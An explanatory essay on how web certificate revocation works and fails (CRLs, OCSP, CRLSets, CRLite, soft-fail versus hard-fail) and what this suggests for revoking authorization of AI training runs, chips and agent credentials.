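# What web certificate revocation failures teach about revoking AI compute authorization

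## Certificates, revocation and the authorization of AI compute

A website proves its identity to a browser with a signed statement called a certificate, and every secure ("https") connection on the web relies on one. Revocation is the cancellation of a certificate before it expires. The organization that issued a certificate must sometimes revoke it quickly, for instance after someone steals the secret key that goes with it. Revoking certificates proved easier than getting browsers to detect the revocations, which they mostly failed to do for about two decades. The web now relies increasingly on certificates that expire quickly.

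People who want to control the computing power (compute) behind advanced AI face a similar problem. A government, chip maker or cloud company may be willing to permit a very large training run, or the operation of an AI agent, only if it can later revoke that permission. Most schemes for doing this are still proposals. Web certificates, by contrast, have served as revocable permissions at global scale for many years, and engineers have documented the failures in detail. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on how the two systems work.

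### How a browser decides to trust a website

A server that offers secure connections has a pair of keys, which are two mathematically linked numbers. It shares the public key and keeps the private key secret. Only the holder of the private key can produce digital signatures that match the public key, and anyone can check the match. A browser can therefore confirm that a server holds a particular private key, but this doesn't show whose key it is, because a fraudster can generate a new pair in a fraction of a second and claim that it belongs to a bank.

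*RFC 5280 PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the technical standard for certificates on the internet, defines a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject, which on the web means a site's domain name. A certificate authority (CA) makes the binding by signing the certificate. Before it signs, the CA tests whether the applicant controls the domain name. According to the security researcher Scott Helme, the CA usually asks the applicant to put a particular code in the domain's public address records or in a file on the site. The certificate is public because the server sends it to every visitor, but a thief who copies it gains nothing without the private key.

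A browser also needs a reason to trust the CA. The CA has its own key, which another certificate authenticates, and this chain of certificates ends in a root certificate that a CA has signed for itself. Since anybody can sign a certificate for themselves, the browser needs a list of acceptable roots before it starts. The team that keeps this list for a browser or an operating system is called a root program. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), CAs apply for a place on Chrome's list, must meet a long set of continuing requirements, and may lose their place if they break them. Much of the detail comes from the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a rulebook that CAs and browser makers write together in a voluntary association. The rulebook has force only because root programs adopt it. A CA that no root program accepts can still sign certificates,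 but visitors to the sites it certifies will see warning pages.

Every certificate also has an expiry date. Since March 15, 2026, the rulebook has limited website certificates to 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in March 2029.

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser receives the certificate and compares the name in it with the address. It follows the signatures up to a root on its list, checks the dates against the clock, and has the server prove that it holds the private key. It contacts only the bank's server to do all this. Cooper notes that because software can check the signature and dates itself, certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unsecured storage. The system scales extremely well because the browser doesn't need to contact anyone else, but revocation takes away that advantage.

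### Withdrawing a certificate before it expires

The clearest reason to revoke a certificate is a stolen private key, because the thief can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. Helme gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read private keys from servers whose operators had done nothing wrong.

A CA must revoke a certificate if it learns that it failed to check properly who controlled the domain name, even if the holder is genuine. In January 2022, Let's Encrypt, a free and highly automated CA, had to revoke about two million certificates because of a technical error in its checks, according to ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs it.

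Holders can also lose a certificate through their own conduct. The CA/Browser Forum requires revocation when a CA obtains evidence that someone misused a certificate, or learns that the holder broke a material term of its agreement or lost the legal right to the domain name, for example through a court's decision. These grounds are closest to what writers on AI licensing have in mind, since their typical case is a company that acquired its chips unlawfully or refuses an inspection. But theft and clerical error would surely occur under AI licensing too, and a scheme that planned only for misconduct would be unprepared for its first mass revocation.

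Revocation on the web is also final. The rulebook forbids CAs from marking a certificate as suspended, and a revocation entry must stay until after the certificate's expiry date. A site that has fixed its problem gets a new certificate, which costs little or nothing. A regulator with doubts about a training run might well prefer to pause it, but the web's current rules offer no precedent for a pause.

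None of this changes the certificate. Both the server's copy and the thief's still have a valid signature and a future expiry date, so a browser that checks only those will accept either copy. Information about the revocation has to reach the browser separately, and there are two standard methods for this.

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a time-stamped list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, which the CA signs and publishes. Software downloads a recent copy and looks for the serial number of the certificate it is checking. Because the CA has signed the list, the software can accept a copy from any source. If a CA issues lists once a week, Cooper notes, it may take up to a week before software can reliably detect a revocation. Under the current rulebook, CAs must publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. If there are no new revocations, they must still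 publish at least every four days, or every seven if all their certificates also support the other method. Even after a CA publishes a new list, a browser with an older copy will miss the latest revocations until it downloads the new one.

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), software asks the CA about a single certificate at the moment of use, instead of checking a list. The request contains the certificate's serial number and short digital fingerprints of the issuer's name and key (*Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future*, 2026). The CA's server answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which means that it has no knowledge of the certificate. An answer may be out of date, because the rulebook allows each one to remain valid for between eight hours and ten days. Both methods also require the CA to be reachable, as the Google engineer Adam Langley pointed out in ImperialViolet's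 *Revocation doesn't work* (2011). When the CA doesn't respond, most browsers have used soft-fail, which means carrying on as if the certificate were valid. CAs must now publish CRLs, while OCSP has been optional since March 2024.

### Compute authorization and its three enforcement points

A compute authorization is a permission that hardware or software requires before it runs a training job or an AI agent. A training job, or training run, is the long computation that produces a model. An agent is a program built around a finished model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as searching a database, sending mail or spending money. The component that checks the authorization and can refuse to proceed is called the enforcement point. On the web, the enforcement point is the browser. For AI there are three candidates, and they differ a good deal in how developed they are.

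Enforcing compute authorization in the chip itself is still a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, under which an AI chip would meter its own work and shut down or slow down when its license ran out. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank CNAS, outlines a similar operating license that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Intel already sells licenses that unlock certain functions of a chip, through a product called Intel On Demand. CNAS also found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia contain many of the security features that an operating license would need.

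Nobody has yet built an off-switch inside a chip that would withstand a determined owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and places these off-switches under "requires R&D", the grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread enough to matter.

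Ansari classes the cloud provider's account and scheduling system, by contrast, as currently deployable and widely used. A customer who rents processors has an account with the provider, whose software decides which jobs run on which machines. The provider can suspend the account, cut the customer's share of AI chips or refuse to deploy a model.

This power is commercial, though, and the provider exercises it under its own terms. The public measures that Ansari surveys in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom either impose duties such as reporting and risk assessment on large models or rely on voluntary testing. None of them requires a training run to have prior permission that an authority could later withdraw. The American measure, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, called for identity checks and reports from cloud companies, and a later order revoked it in January 2025.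 The cloud provider's control is also limited because a customer can move to a provider in a less strict jurisdiction, and a company that owns its data center is not subject to this check.

The third enforcement point is the gateway, the software that controls access to a tool or model by accepting or rejecting the credentials an agent presents. Basic gateways already exist. Online services have long issued keys and access tokens to programs and revoked them when necessary, and agents can use the same kinds of credentials. A common system for revoking an agent's authority wherever it has spread, including any authority it has delegated to other agents, is harder to build and mostly does not exist yet.

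The effect of a refusal also depends on what the gateway controls access to. Refusing access to the model stops the computation the agent depends on, whereas a gateway that controls only a tool can take away that tool but leaves the program running.

The table compares the roles. The injured party is whoever is harmed when the checker accepts an authorization it should have refused.

| | Website certificate | License in an AI chip | Cloud account | Agent credential |
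|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | CA | Chip maker or regulator | Cloud provider, perhaps on a regulator's orders | Organization that deploys the agent, or the service it uses |
| Holder | Website operator | Owner or operator of the chip | Customer who rents the chips | Agent, on behalf of a person or company |
| Checker | Visitor's browser | The chip itself | Provider's account and scheduling system | Gateway in front of the tool or model |
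| Injured party | Visitor, and the site that an impostor imitates | The public, or other parties to an agreement | The public, and sometimes the provider | Owner of the data, money or systems within the agent's reach |
| Status in 2026 | In use worldwide | Proposal; related commercial products exist | In use commercially; public permits for training runs are a proposal | Basic credentials in use; withdrawal across many services largely a proposal |

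### Where AI departs from the web

With web certificates, the user runs the revocation check in their own browser and may lose money if it fails, so they want it to work and install the updates that improve it. The attacker is somebody else, with a stolen key or access to the network. A licensed AI chip would sit in a data center belonging to the company or state that it restrains. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has historically protected users against outsiders, whereas here the users themselves could be the attackers. CNAS adds that manufacturers have not typically designed today's commercial security features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

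This weakens any lesson of the form "the browser makers fixed it with an update". A chip's owner may not want the update. (The design in the CNAS report meets the objection by blocking any chip whose internal software is out of date, which is a much harsher measure than any browser maker needs against its own users.)

The two other AI cases, cloud providers and gateways, fall in between. A cloud provider owns its checker and has no need to break into it, but the holder is a paying and possibly very large customer, so the provider loses revenue each time it refuses. A gateway often belongs to the organization whose data it guards, so its position is closest to the browser's.

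Chips would also differ from browsers in how easily their list of acceptable issuers could be changed. Google can drop a CA from Chrome's list. In the chip design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip would hold the license provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify. This would keep the owner from substituting a friendlier issuer, but it would also make it very hard to replace a provider that had lost its private key or abused its position, unless the designers had planned for this before manufacture.

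AI workloads can also last much longer than web connections. A browser checks a certificate when it opens a connection, and most connections are brief, so it may catch a missed revocation at the next visit. A frontier training run, which aims at a model as capable as the best in existence, lasts for weeks, and a check on the first day can't detect a revocation made later. Either the enforcement point must check repeatedly during the run, or each authorization must be small enough to run out before the run ends. Refusal is also far more disruptive for a training run, since halting it can leave an enormous cluster of processors idle, while a browser that rejects a certificate only keeps someone from a web page. An agent may also work for a long time, but the gateway can check again each time the agent calls a tool.

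A CA operating at the scale of Let's Encrypt could not know its customers individually or telephone them all. Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites in 2025, up from 492 million a year earlier, according to ISRG. One certificate can cover several websites, so the number of certificates may be lower. Tech Newsday's *Let’s Encrypt issues three billionth certificate* gives an older, direct count of 239 million active certificates in November 2022. ISRG's *10 years* (2025) reports that by late 2025 Let's Encrypt was often issuing ten million certificates a day, many of them replacements for expiring ones.

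According to O'Gara and colleagues, only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI, so an authority could keep a short contact list covering all of them. There are far more enforcement points, because a single developer may train on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and each chip would need a valid license. O'Gara and colleagues list how to verify licenses across so many chips as an open question.

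There may be very many agents, possibly more than there are certificates, and it is not obvious how to count them, since one program can start others that finish within minutes. The web has long struggled to get revocations to every checker, and this problem is therefore likely to be worse for agents than for frontier training runs. A training run has few holders to notify, and the main difficulty is that a holder may have strong reasons to ignore the notice.

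## Getting a revocation to the machine that must obey it

A CA can't know which browsers will encounter a certificate it has revoked, so it has to make the revocation available to all of them. At first, browsers had to fetch revocations from the CA, either as a complete list or for one certificate at a time. Later, browser makers collected the revocations and sent them to browsers through their own update channels. Changing who delivered the data improved revocation more than any change to the certificates did, although it took many years and Chrome still received only a small part of the data in 2025.

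### Downloading the whole list

To look up one certificate in a CRL, a browser has to download the whole list. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) measured the size of these downloads by collecting 2,800 CRLs every day for six months. Entries averaged 38 bytes, and half of the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but those small lists covered very few certificates. The median certificate's list was 51 KB, and the largest list, one of Apple's, was 76 MB. The browser had to finish the download before it could safely complete the connection. CAs could split their lists into smaller ones, but GoDaddy used 322 lists and its average certificate still depended on one larger than a megabyte.

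A mass revocation can raise these costs sharply. Heartbleed, a bug that exposed servers' private keys, became public on April 7, 2014. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies' sites, replaced all the certificates it managed and then revoked the old ones. This added almost 134,000 entries to one revocation list of the CA GlobalSign, according to Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* (2014). The list grew from about 22 KB to 4.7 MB within days, and browsers downloading it created about 40 gigabits per second of new traffic. Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) estimates that this traffic would cost $400,000 a month at $10 per megabit per second, or over $950,000 at Amazon's published rates. Both estimates come from a company that sells such capacity. GlobalSign didn't pay, because Cloudflare was already helping to distribute its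 lists and absorbed the load for free. Otherwise the CA would have had to pay for revoking certificates that needed to be revoked, and Cloudflare gave this as a reason others were slow to revoke in bulk.

Most affected website operators did not promptly ask for a revocation. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, used roughly weekly scans of the internet from October 2013 to April 2014 to study valid certificates for the million most popular domains. Many servers had installed the fix before the researchers tested them, so the researchers identified previously vulnerable servers by a combination of features that only the affected encryption software showed. They found 107,712 certificates whose keys attackers could have stolen. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, operators had replaced 26.7% of these certificates,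 and more than 87% remained unrevoked. Of the replacements that the researchers attributed to Heartbleed, 4.1% reused the old key and so gave no protection if that key had been stolen. Revocations also dropped sharply at weekends, which suggests that people were doing much of the work by hand.

These figures measure how diligent certificate holders were, since requesting revocation was mostly up to them. A regulator withdrawing a training license wouldn't need the developer to request it. The closer parallel is a company whose agents' credentials have leaked. The company has to notice the leak, replace the credentials and cancel the old ones, and the Heartbleed record gives little reason to expect it to do all three.

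### Asking about one certificate at a time

OCSP solved the size problem. Liu and colleagues noted that a query and its answer typically took less than 1 KB, however many certificates the CA had revoked. But the browser had to wait for the answer. The median wait in Firefox was 100 milliseconds, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, which describes the system that later replaced these queries.

CAs also had to run a service that answered nearly every browser that used OCSP. At its peak in early 2025, Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion queries a month. Aas's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* gives the rate as more than 140,000 a second. A worldwide delivery network donated by the company Akamai answered most of these queries from stored copies, but about 15,000 a second still reached Let's Encrypt's own servers.

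Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason for closing the service. Each query showed the CA which website someone was visiting and from which internet address. Let's Encrypt deliberately kept no record of this, but Aas pointed out that a CA could retain the data by accident or be legally compelled to collect it. Others could also read the queries, since browsers usually sent them unencrypted. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, observes that a powerful adversary could get a very good idea of which addresses visited which sites by intercepting the queries to only a couple of large CAs.

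Users got very little protection in return for all this. Browsers that used OCSP generally accepted a certificate if they got no answer, so an attacker who controlled the network could block the query. Chrome stopped routine OCSP checks in 2012.

In a more private variant called stapling, the website's server fetches the CA's signed answer about the site's certificate and attaches it to each connection, so the CA learns only that the site is operating. But website operators had to turn stapling on, and in 2015 Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates were on servers that consistently supported it. A stricter version, Must-Staple, required browsers to refuse the connection if the answer was missing. Firefox supported it, but Chrome and Safari did not. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* reports that popular web servers still implemented stapling in ways that risked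 taking sites offline.

OCSP was expensive for CAs, bad for privacy and of little use against an attacker by August 2023, when the CA/Browser Forum voted to make it optional. Ristić interprets the vote as a decision to sidestep revocation checking, because the same ballot made CRLs mandatory and created a class of certificates too short-lived to need revocation. Microsoft's root program, the last to require OCSP, dropped the requirement in October 2024. Let's Encrypt then removed the address of its OCSP service from new certificates, waited more than 90 days for every certificate containing the address to expire, and shut the service down on August 6, 2025.

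### Pushing a short list to the browser

Google had meanwhile started to deliver revocations itself. Its servers collect the CAs' lists, select some of the entries and send them to every copy of Chrome in a file called a CRLSet. Chrome checks certificates against this local file, so it doesn't send a query that would delay the connection or reveal which site the user is visiting.

But CRLSets covered few revocations. When Liu and colleagues examined them in 2015, Google limited the file to 250 KB, and only 0.35% of the about 11.5 million revocations in the CAs' lists had ever appeared in a CRLSet. Coverage was somewhat better for popular sites, but CRLSets still included only 41 of the 392 revoked certificates for the thousand most visited domains. Of the revocations that Google did include, 60% appeared within a day and over 90% within two.

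The same team also found, from 74 scans of the internet between October 2013 and March 2015, that CAs had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed the share was a little over 1%. To test which browsers checked for revocation, they built 244 test cases, with revocations at different points in the chain of certificates and with the CA's servers sometimes unreachable, and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Internet Explorer performed the most checks. Firefox ignored CRLs entirely, and Chrome made few checks beyond its CRLSet except for more expensive certificates that required a stricter identity check. No desktop browser in its default settings handled every case correctly, and none of the phone browsers they tested checked for revocation at all.

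Much of this has since changed. According to a July 2024 message to Chrome's developers, cited in *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025), Chrome should now block a certificate within 24 to 48 hours if the CA has recorded a stolen or exposed key as the reason for revoking it. By 2025 CRLSets had grown to about 600 KB and held about 35,000 revocations, which was still only about 1% of the total.

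Sending browsers only 1% of revocations may be enough if that includes the dangerous ones, since many revocations are administrative. A site that closes or changes its name, for example, may revoke a certificate whose key nobody has stolen. Mozilla objects that nobody can reliably identify the dangerous revocations, because CAs give no specific reason for about half of all revocations and often use the reason codes ambiguously. A certificate holder may also prefer not to disclose a theft. On this view, the browser needs the full set of revocations, and the difficulty is making it small enough to send.

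### How CRLite fits every revocation into a small download

The CRLs of all the CAs that Firefox trusts came to about 300 MB in 2025. *CRLite*, a 2017 paper by Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, proposed a system of the same name that compresses such lists with a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at zero. To add a certificate, the software runs its identifying details through several mathematical functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To test a certificate, it calculates the positions again. If any of those bits is still zero, the software never added the certificate. If all of them are one, it probably did, but other certificates may have set the same bits.

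A browser can't block websites because of coincidences. Larisch and colleagues removed them by exploiting the fact that the full set of certificates is knowable. CAs now enter new certificates in public registers called Certificate Transparency logs, so the organization that builds the filter can test it in advance against every certificate a browser is likely to meet. Suppose there are 1,000 revoked certificates and 100,000 valid ones:

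1. Put the revoked certificates into a filter that gives false matches for 1% of the others, and test all the valid ones against it. About 99,000 don't match, so they can't be revoked. About 1,000 match by coincidence.
2. Put those 1,000 valid certificates into another filter, which can be much smaller because it may give false matches half the time. Test the revoked certificates against it. About 500 match by coincidence.
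3. Put those 500 revoked certificates into a new filter, and test the 1,000 valid certificates from step 2 against it. About 500 match.
4. Keep adding filters, alternating between valid and revoked certificates, until one of them produces no false matches.

The browser checks the certificate against the filters in the same order and stops at the first one it doesn't match. The certificate is valid if that filter holds revoked certificates, and revoked if it holds valid ones. A certificate that matches every filter belongs to whichever group the last filter holds. The result is exact for every certificate in the original set.

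With well-chosen rates of false matches, the filters take about 1.44*r* log₂(*n*/*r*) + 4.2*r* bits for *r* revoked certificates out of *n*. In the example, that is about 14 bits per revoked certificate, compared with 304 bits (38 bytes) for an average CRL entry in 2015. Using data from January 2017, Larisch and colleagues estimated that browsers would need to download 10 MB initially and 580 KB in daily updates.

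Mozilla built the system, but its filters became too large as the web grew. By mid-2024 they averaged 18 MB, and a user would have had to download about 26 MB every ten days. Schanck gives this as one reason Mozilla never turned on the early version for all Firefox users.

His replacement, called Clubcard, needs only two stages. The first is a filter that narrows the field to the revoked certificates and a comparable number of valid ones. The second stores roughly one bit for each certificate that remains, marking it as revoked or valid. In the example above, this design takes about 9 bits per revoked certificate instead of 14.

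Clubcard also divides the certificates by issuer before compressing them. If revocations were scattered at random among *n* certificates, the smallest possible encoding would take about *n* × *H*(*r*/*n*) bits, where *r* is the number of revoked certificates and *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The function *H* measures uncertainty, so it is zero when none or all of the certificates are revoked and highest when half are. On October 31, 2024, Mozilla's servers counted 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones, for which the formula gives almost 9 MB. Clubcard needed only 7.0 MB, because some CAs revoke far more often than others and a CA with no revocations takes almost no space.

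Mozilla turned the new CRLite on for all desktop users with Firefox 137. In 2025 it required downloading an average of 300 KB a day, through a 4 MB file every 45 days and updates every 12 hours. Some of the reduction from 7 MB came from a fall in the number of revoked certificates, to about four million, rather than from better compression. The set includes all revocations of certificates in the public logs. In Firefox Nightly, the test version, CRLite handled 93% of checks. Another 5% involved certificates outside the set, probably very new ones and those from private CAs, and 2% involved users who had not yet downloaded the data. As the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

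Revocation on the web is now workable, at least in Firefox on desktop computers, so the common verdict that it doesn't work is out of date there. It became workable because Mozilla writes the software that does the checking, has its own channel for sending data to that software, and has power over the issuers. An earlier version of CRLite missed many revocations because some CAs, including Let's Encrypt, published them only through OCSP. Mozilla's root program then required CAs to disclose their CRLs in a shared database, and CRLite now gets its data from there. CRLite took eight years to go from the original proposal to general release, so the mathematics was easier than the deployment.

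Of the AI enforcement points, the cloud provider's scheduling system comes closest to meeting these conditions, because the provider can send it new data at any time. Gateways have many owners, each of whom would have to subscribe to the right lists. The maker of an AI chip can write the software that checks a license, but the chip's owner may be able to cut every channel between the maker and the chip.

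### Counting what an AI authority would revoke

The web needed this compression because any browser may encounter any of 900 million certificates. Few AI permissions would create that problem. If an authority licensed frontier training runs and revoked a thousand of them, a plain list at 38 bytes per entry would take 38 KB. A list naming each chip in a cluster of 100,000 would take 3.8 MB, which is trivial for a data center, and the authority would need only one entry if a single license covered the whole cluster.

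A chip that checks its own license doesn't need a full revocation list, because a short signed message can carry the status of that one license. Getting the message past an owner who wants the run to continue is much harder, and compression doesn't help with that. The owner could disconnect the cluster from the internet or filter out the message. Whether the run stops then depends on what the chip does when no message arrives.

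Lists of revoked chips would be more useful to other machines. *Atlas* (2026), a design for authenticating internet-connected devices from different manufacturers, borrows the CRLite approach. For each manufacturer, a central service publishes a compressed list of revoked devices. Gateways subscribe to the lists and cut off any device they find there, without contacting the CA. A cloud company could screen chips the same way before admitting them to its network, for example to detect stolen ones. Such screening would not stop a chip that never leaves its owner's data center.

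Agents could bring back the problem of oversized CRLs. A busy deployment may give a separate access token to each agent, including those that other agents start. If a hypothetical deployment issued a billion tokens a day and had to revoke 1% of them, the day's ten million revocations, at 38 bytes each, would fill 380 MB, more than all the web's CRLs combined in 2025.

With Clubcard's efficiency, the same list would shrink to about 11 MB. But Clubcard gives exact answers only because its builder knows every certificate, so the company would need a complete and up-to-date register of every token, including those its agents issued to each other. Delays are a problem even on the web. Certificate Transparency logs typically have up to 24 hours to publish a new certificate, and Schanck believes most of the certificates missing from CRLite are ones that CAs issued within that window. Firefox then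 fetches updates only every 12 hours. A token that lasts an hour could expire before the first update that could include it.

The problem may be milder than we would expect from these numbers. Gateways sit in data centers with fast connections, not on phones, and many would need only the tokens for one service. Where one company runs both the agents and the gateway, the gateway could also query the issuer directly on every call. Ristić thinks OCSP may survive in private settings like this. The difficult case is a service, such as a bank or mail provider, that accepts agents from thousands of outside companies.

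The most promising remedy for them is to revoke tokens in groups. Schanck calculated what a mass revocation would do to CRLite, using an imaginary CA with 180 million certificates that normally revokes one in a thousand. The CA normally adds about 0.29 MB to the download. If it revoked a random half of its certificates, it would add 25.4 MB. In a more realistic accident, it would have to revoke all 14 million certificates issued in one week, which would add 10.6 MB under the current division by issuer. If the data were also divided by expiry date, the CA would add only 0.27 MB, slightly less than before the accident, because it takes very little data to record that a whole batch is revoked.

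The same idea is simpler still if the issuer numbers its credentials in sequence. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (Chopra and Rathi, 2026) proposes this for private computer clusters and mobile networks. Each certificate's serial number is its position in the issuer's log, and the issuer revokes certificates by giving a range of positions, which removes the need for separate CRL or OCSP servers. An agent system could number tokens by deployment, or have each token name the permission it descends from, so that one entry would cancel a whole group. This would also stop agents in the group that have done nothing wrong. To make the method useful, the issuer would have to choose the groups before issuing the tokens, when nobody knows which tokens will cause trouble.

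### What status queries would reveal about a laboratory

Direct queries are still attractive for training licenses, because with so few licensees the query volume would hardly matter. A chip or cluster could check with the authority every hour that its license was still valid. But the privacy problem that ended OCSP at Let's Encrypt would remain, and in some ways it would be worse.

An OCSP query showed a CA that somebody had visited a certain website. License queries would show when a laboratory started a training run, how long it lasted and how often it broke down and restarted. If every chip asked separately, the number of queries would reveal the size of the cluster, and the IP addresses they came from might reveal its location. Over a year, the authority's logs would roughly outline the company's research schedule, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would have reason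 to want. Queries about agents' tokens could show which customers' systems an agent was working in and when.

Encrypting the queries would hide their contents from outsiders, although the timing and volume of the traffic might still reveal something. The authority would still see the queries in full, and it could lose the logs or receive a court order for them. Aas described the same two risks for CAs.

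The comparison with web users is imperfect, because people don't have to tell the CA which web pages they open, while a laboratory licensed for a very large training run has probably already had to report the run's size and location. Licensing is meant to produce some disclosure. But a company can negotiate what goes into a report and check it before sending it. It has no such control over what the timing of its queries reveals, so the authority may receive far more detail than any rule entitles it to.

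Several designs would reduce the leak. The laboratory could ask about all its licenses at fixed times, whether or not it was using them, so that its queries did not reveal its activity. It could fetch one signed response for a whole cluster and pass it on to the chips, much as a web server staples an OCSP response. Or the authority could publish a list for everyone to download, and would not learn who was running what.

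A public list can also compromise privacy, though. A casual reader learns little from the serial numbers in a CRL when there are millions of them. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a single new entry on a list of revoked training licenses could let the industry guess whose run had lost its license. An authority that wanted to keep a revocation confidential, perhaps while the developer contested it, would have to send the notice privately to the few enforcement points that needed it.

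## Deciding what happens when a status check gets no answer

A browser, chip or gateway that checks whether an authorization is still valid may get no reply, so its designers have to choose a default. It can proceed anyway (soft-fail), as most browsers have done, or refuse to proceed until it receives an answer (hard-fail). Soft-fail made online revocation checks nearly useless against the attackers who mattered most. Browser makers had good reasons for choosing it, but some of those reasons don't apply to a chip whose owner wants to ignore the authority.

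### How an attacker arranges the silence

Langley published a test on his blog, ImperialViolet, in March 2011. His proxy, a program between the browser and the internet, let connections to secure websites through but returned an error for every other request, including all revocation checks. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari showed no sign of trouble. Firefox on Windows removed a mark that indicated a stricter identity check, a small change that Langley missed until a reader pointed it out. Chrome on Windows displayed a warning, but it also used that warning for pages that mixed secure and insecure content, and Langley suspected that many people would ignore it.

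He concluded that revocation didn't work, and he gave the fullest version of the argument three years later, in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014):

1. A thief who has a website's private key and its revoked certificate can't use them until visitors' traffic reaches the thief instead of the real site.
2. The thief therefore needs control over part of the network. Usually this part is close to the visitor, such as a fake Wi-Fi hotspot or an internet provider. A government that controls the cables into a country is in the same position.
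3. From there, the thief can intercept all of the visitor's traffic, including the browser's query to the CA.
4. The thief blocks the query, and the browser gets no answer.
5. Under soft-fail, the browser accepts the revoked certificate.

The check works when nobody is misusing the certificate and fails during an attack. Langley compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012).

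In 2011 he still thought soft-fail could work in only one case, when the attacker was close to the website. Such an attacker could intercept all the site's traffic but probably not its visitors' queries to the CA, so the visitors would learn of the revocation. By 2014 he thought soft-fail was ineffective here too. The attacker could save a signed "good" answer from before the revocation and attach it to each connection until the answer expired several days later, by which time the site's owner would usually have noticed the hijacking. CAs also issue certificates to whoever appears to control a site, so an attacker who controlled its traffic could get new certificates from one CA after another.

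The company GRC objected that soft-fail could still protect people who had already downloaded a CRL. As Langley paraphrases the argument in ImperialViolet (2014), a browser could fetch the list on a safe network and later use its saved copy to recognize the revoked certificate on a hostile network. This works only if the browser downloaded the right CA's list after the revocation and before the attack, and the copy has not expired. Pushing revocations to every browser, as Chrome does, makes this kind of protection depend much less on chance. An attacker can defeat a live query by blocking it during the attack, but to defeat a pushed list, the attacker has to block the victim's updates continuously from the moment of revocation.

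Langley did think soft-fail was useful for checking signatures on downloaded software. A criminal who emails someone a malicious program doesn't control the recipient's network, so a query about the program's certificate will normally get through. To block it, the criminal would need a second, much harder attack. The value of soft-fail therefore depends on whether the person who benefits from an unanswered check can prevent the answer from arriving.

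### Why browsers would not refuse

Hard-fail would have stopped the thief in Langley's argument, but it would also have broken many legitimate connections. Hotels and airports often make people log in through a web page before they can use the Wi-Fi. That page frequently needs a certificate, but the network blocks access to everything else, including the CA, until the user logs in. A browser that required an answer from the CA would not open the login page, so the user could not log in and the browser could not reach the CA.

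CAs' servers also break down. Langley imagined the CA Verisign corrupting its revocation database and needing six hours to rebuild it. With hard-fail, large parts of the secure web would be down during that time, and he feared that websites would hesitate to use secure connections at all. An attacker who overwhelmed a CA's status server with traffic could also take down all the sites that depended on it, and Langley doubted that CAs could afford the extra capacity to resist this.

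Outages turned out to be common. In 2018, *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, by Chung, Lok and colleagues, tested 536 OCSP servers with hourly queries from six places around the world for four months. It found that 36.8% had at least one outage, typically of a few hours, and that two never answered a query successfully. On April 25, a two-hour failure at the CA Comodo prevented clients in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul from checking the certificates of about 163,000 of the million most popular domains. If browsers had used hard-fail, people in the affected regions could have lost access to any of those sites for which they had no stored answer.

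Neither default was satisfactory, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one check in 100 fails for innocent reasons, and that one connection in a million involves an attacker who has a revoked certificate and blocks the check. Soft-fail stops none of these attacks. Hard-fail stops them all, but it also refuses about 10,000 legitimate connections for each attack. Almost all unanswered checks have innocent causes, so a missing answer alone is weak evidence of an attack.

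### Making the website bring the proof

In OCSP stapling, the website's server supplies the CA's signed answer. Stapling alone is still soft-fail, because an attacker can leave out the answer and the browser will usually connect anyway. With Must-Staple, the CA closes that gap by putting an instruction to hard-fail in the certificate.

Stapling makes hard-fail much less fragile. A hotel's network can't interfere, since the answer arrives over the same connection as the certificate. The server can also fetch a new answer long before the old one expires. Chung and colleagues found that the median answer was valid for a week, so a server that kept its copy could keep using it through an outage of a few hours without any visitor noticing. They concluded that the outages they had measured need not prevent adoption of Must-Staple.

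Web server software was a bigger problem. When Chung and colleagues tested Apache and Nginx, two popular programs, neither fetched an answer before the first visitor arrived. Apache made that visitor wait, while Nginx sent the certificate without an answer, which a browser that enforced Must-Staple would reject. Apache also deleted its stored answer if it failed to get a new one, even when the old answer was still valid, so a brief outage at the CA could take a site offline. Nginx kept the old answer until it expired, as the design required.

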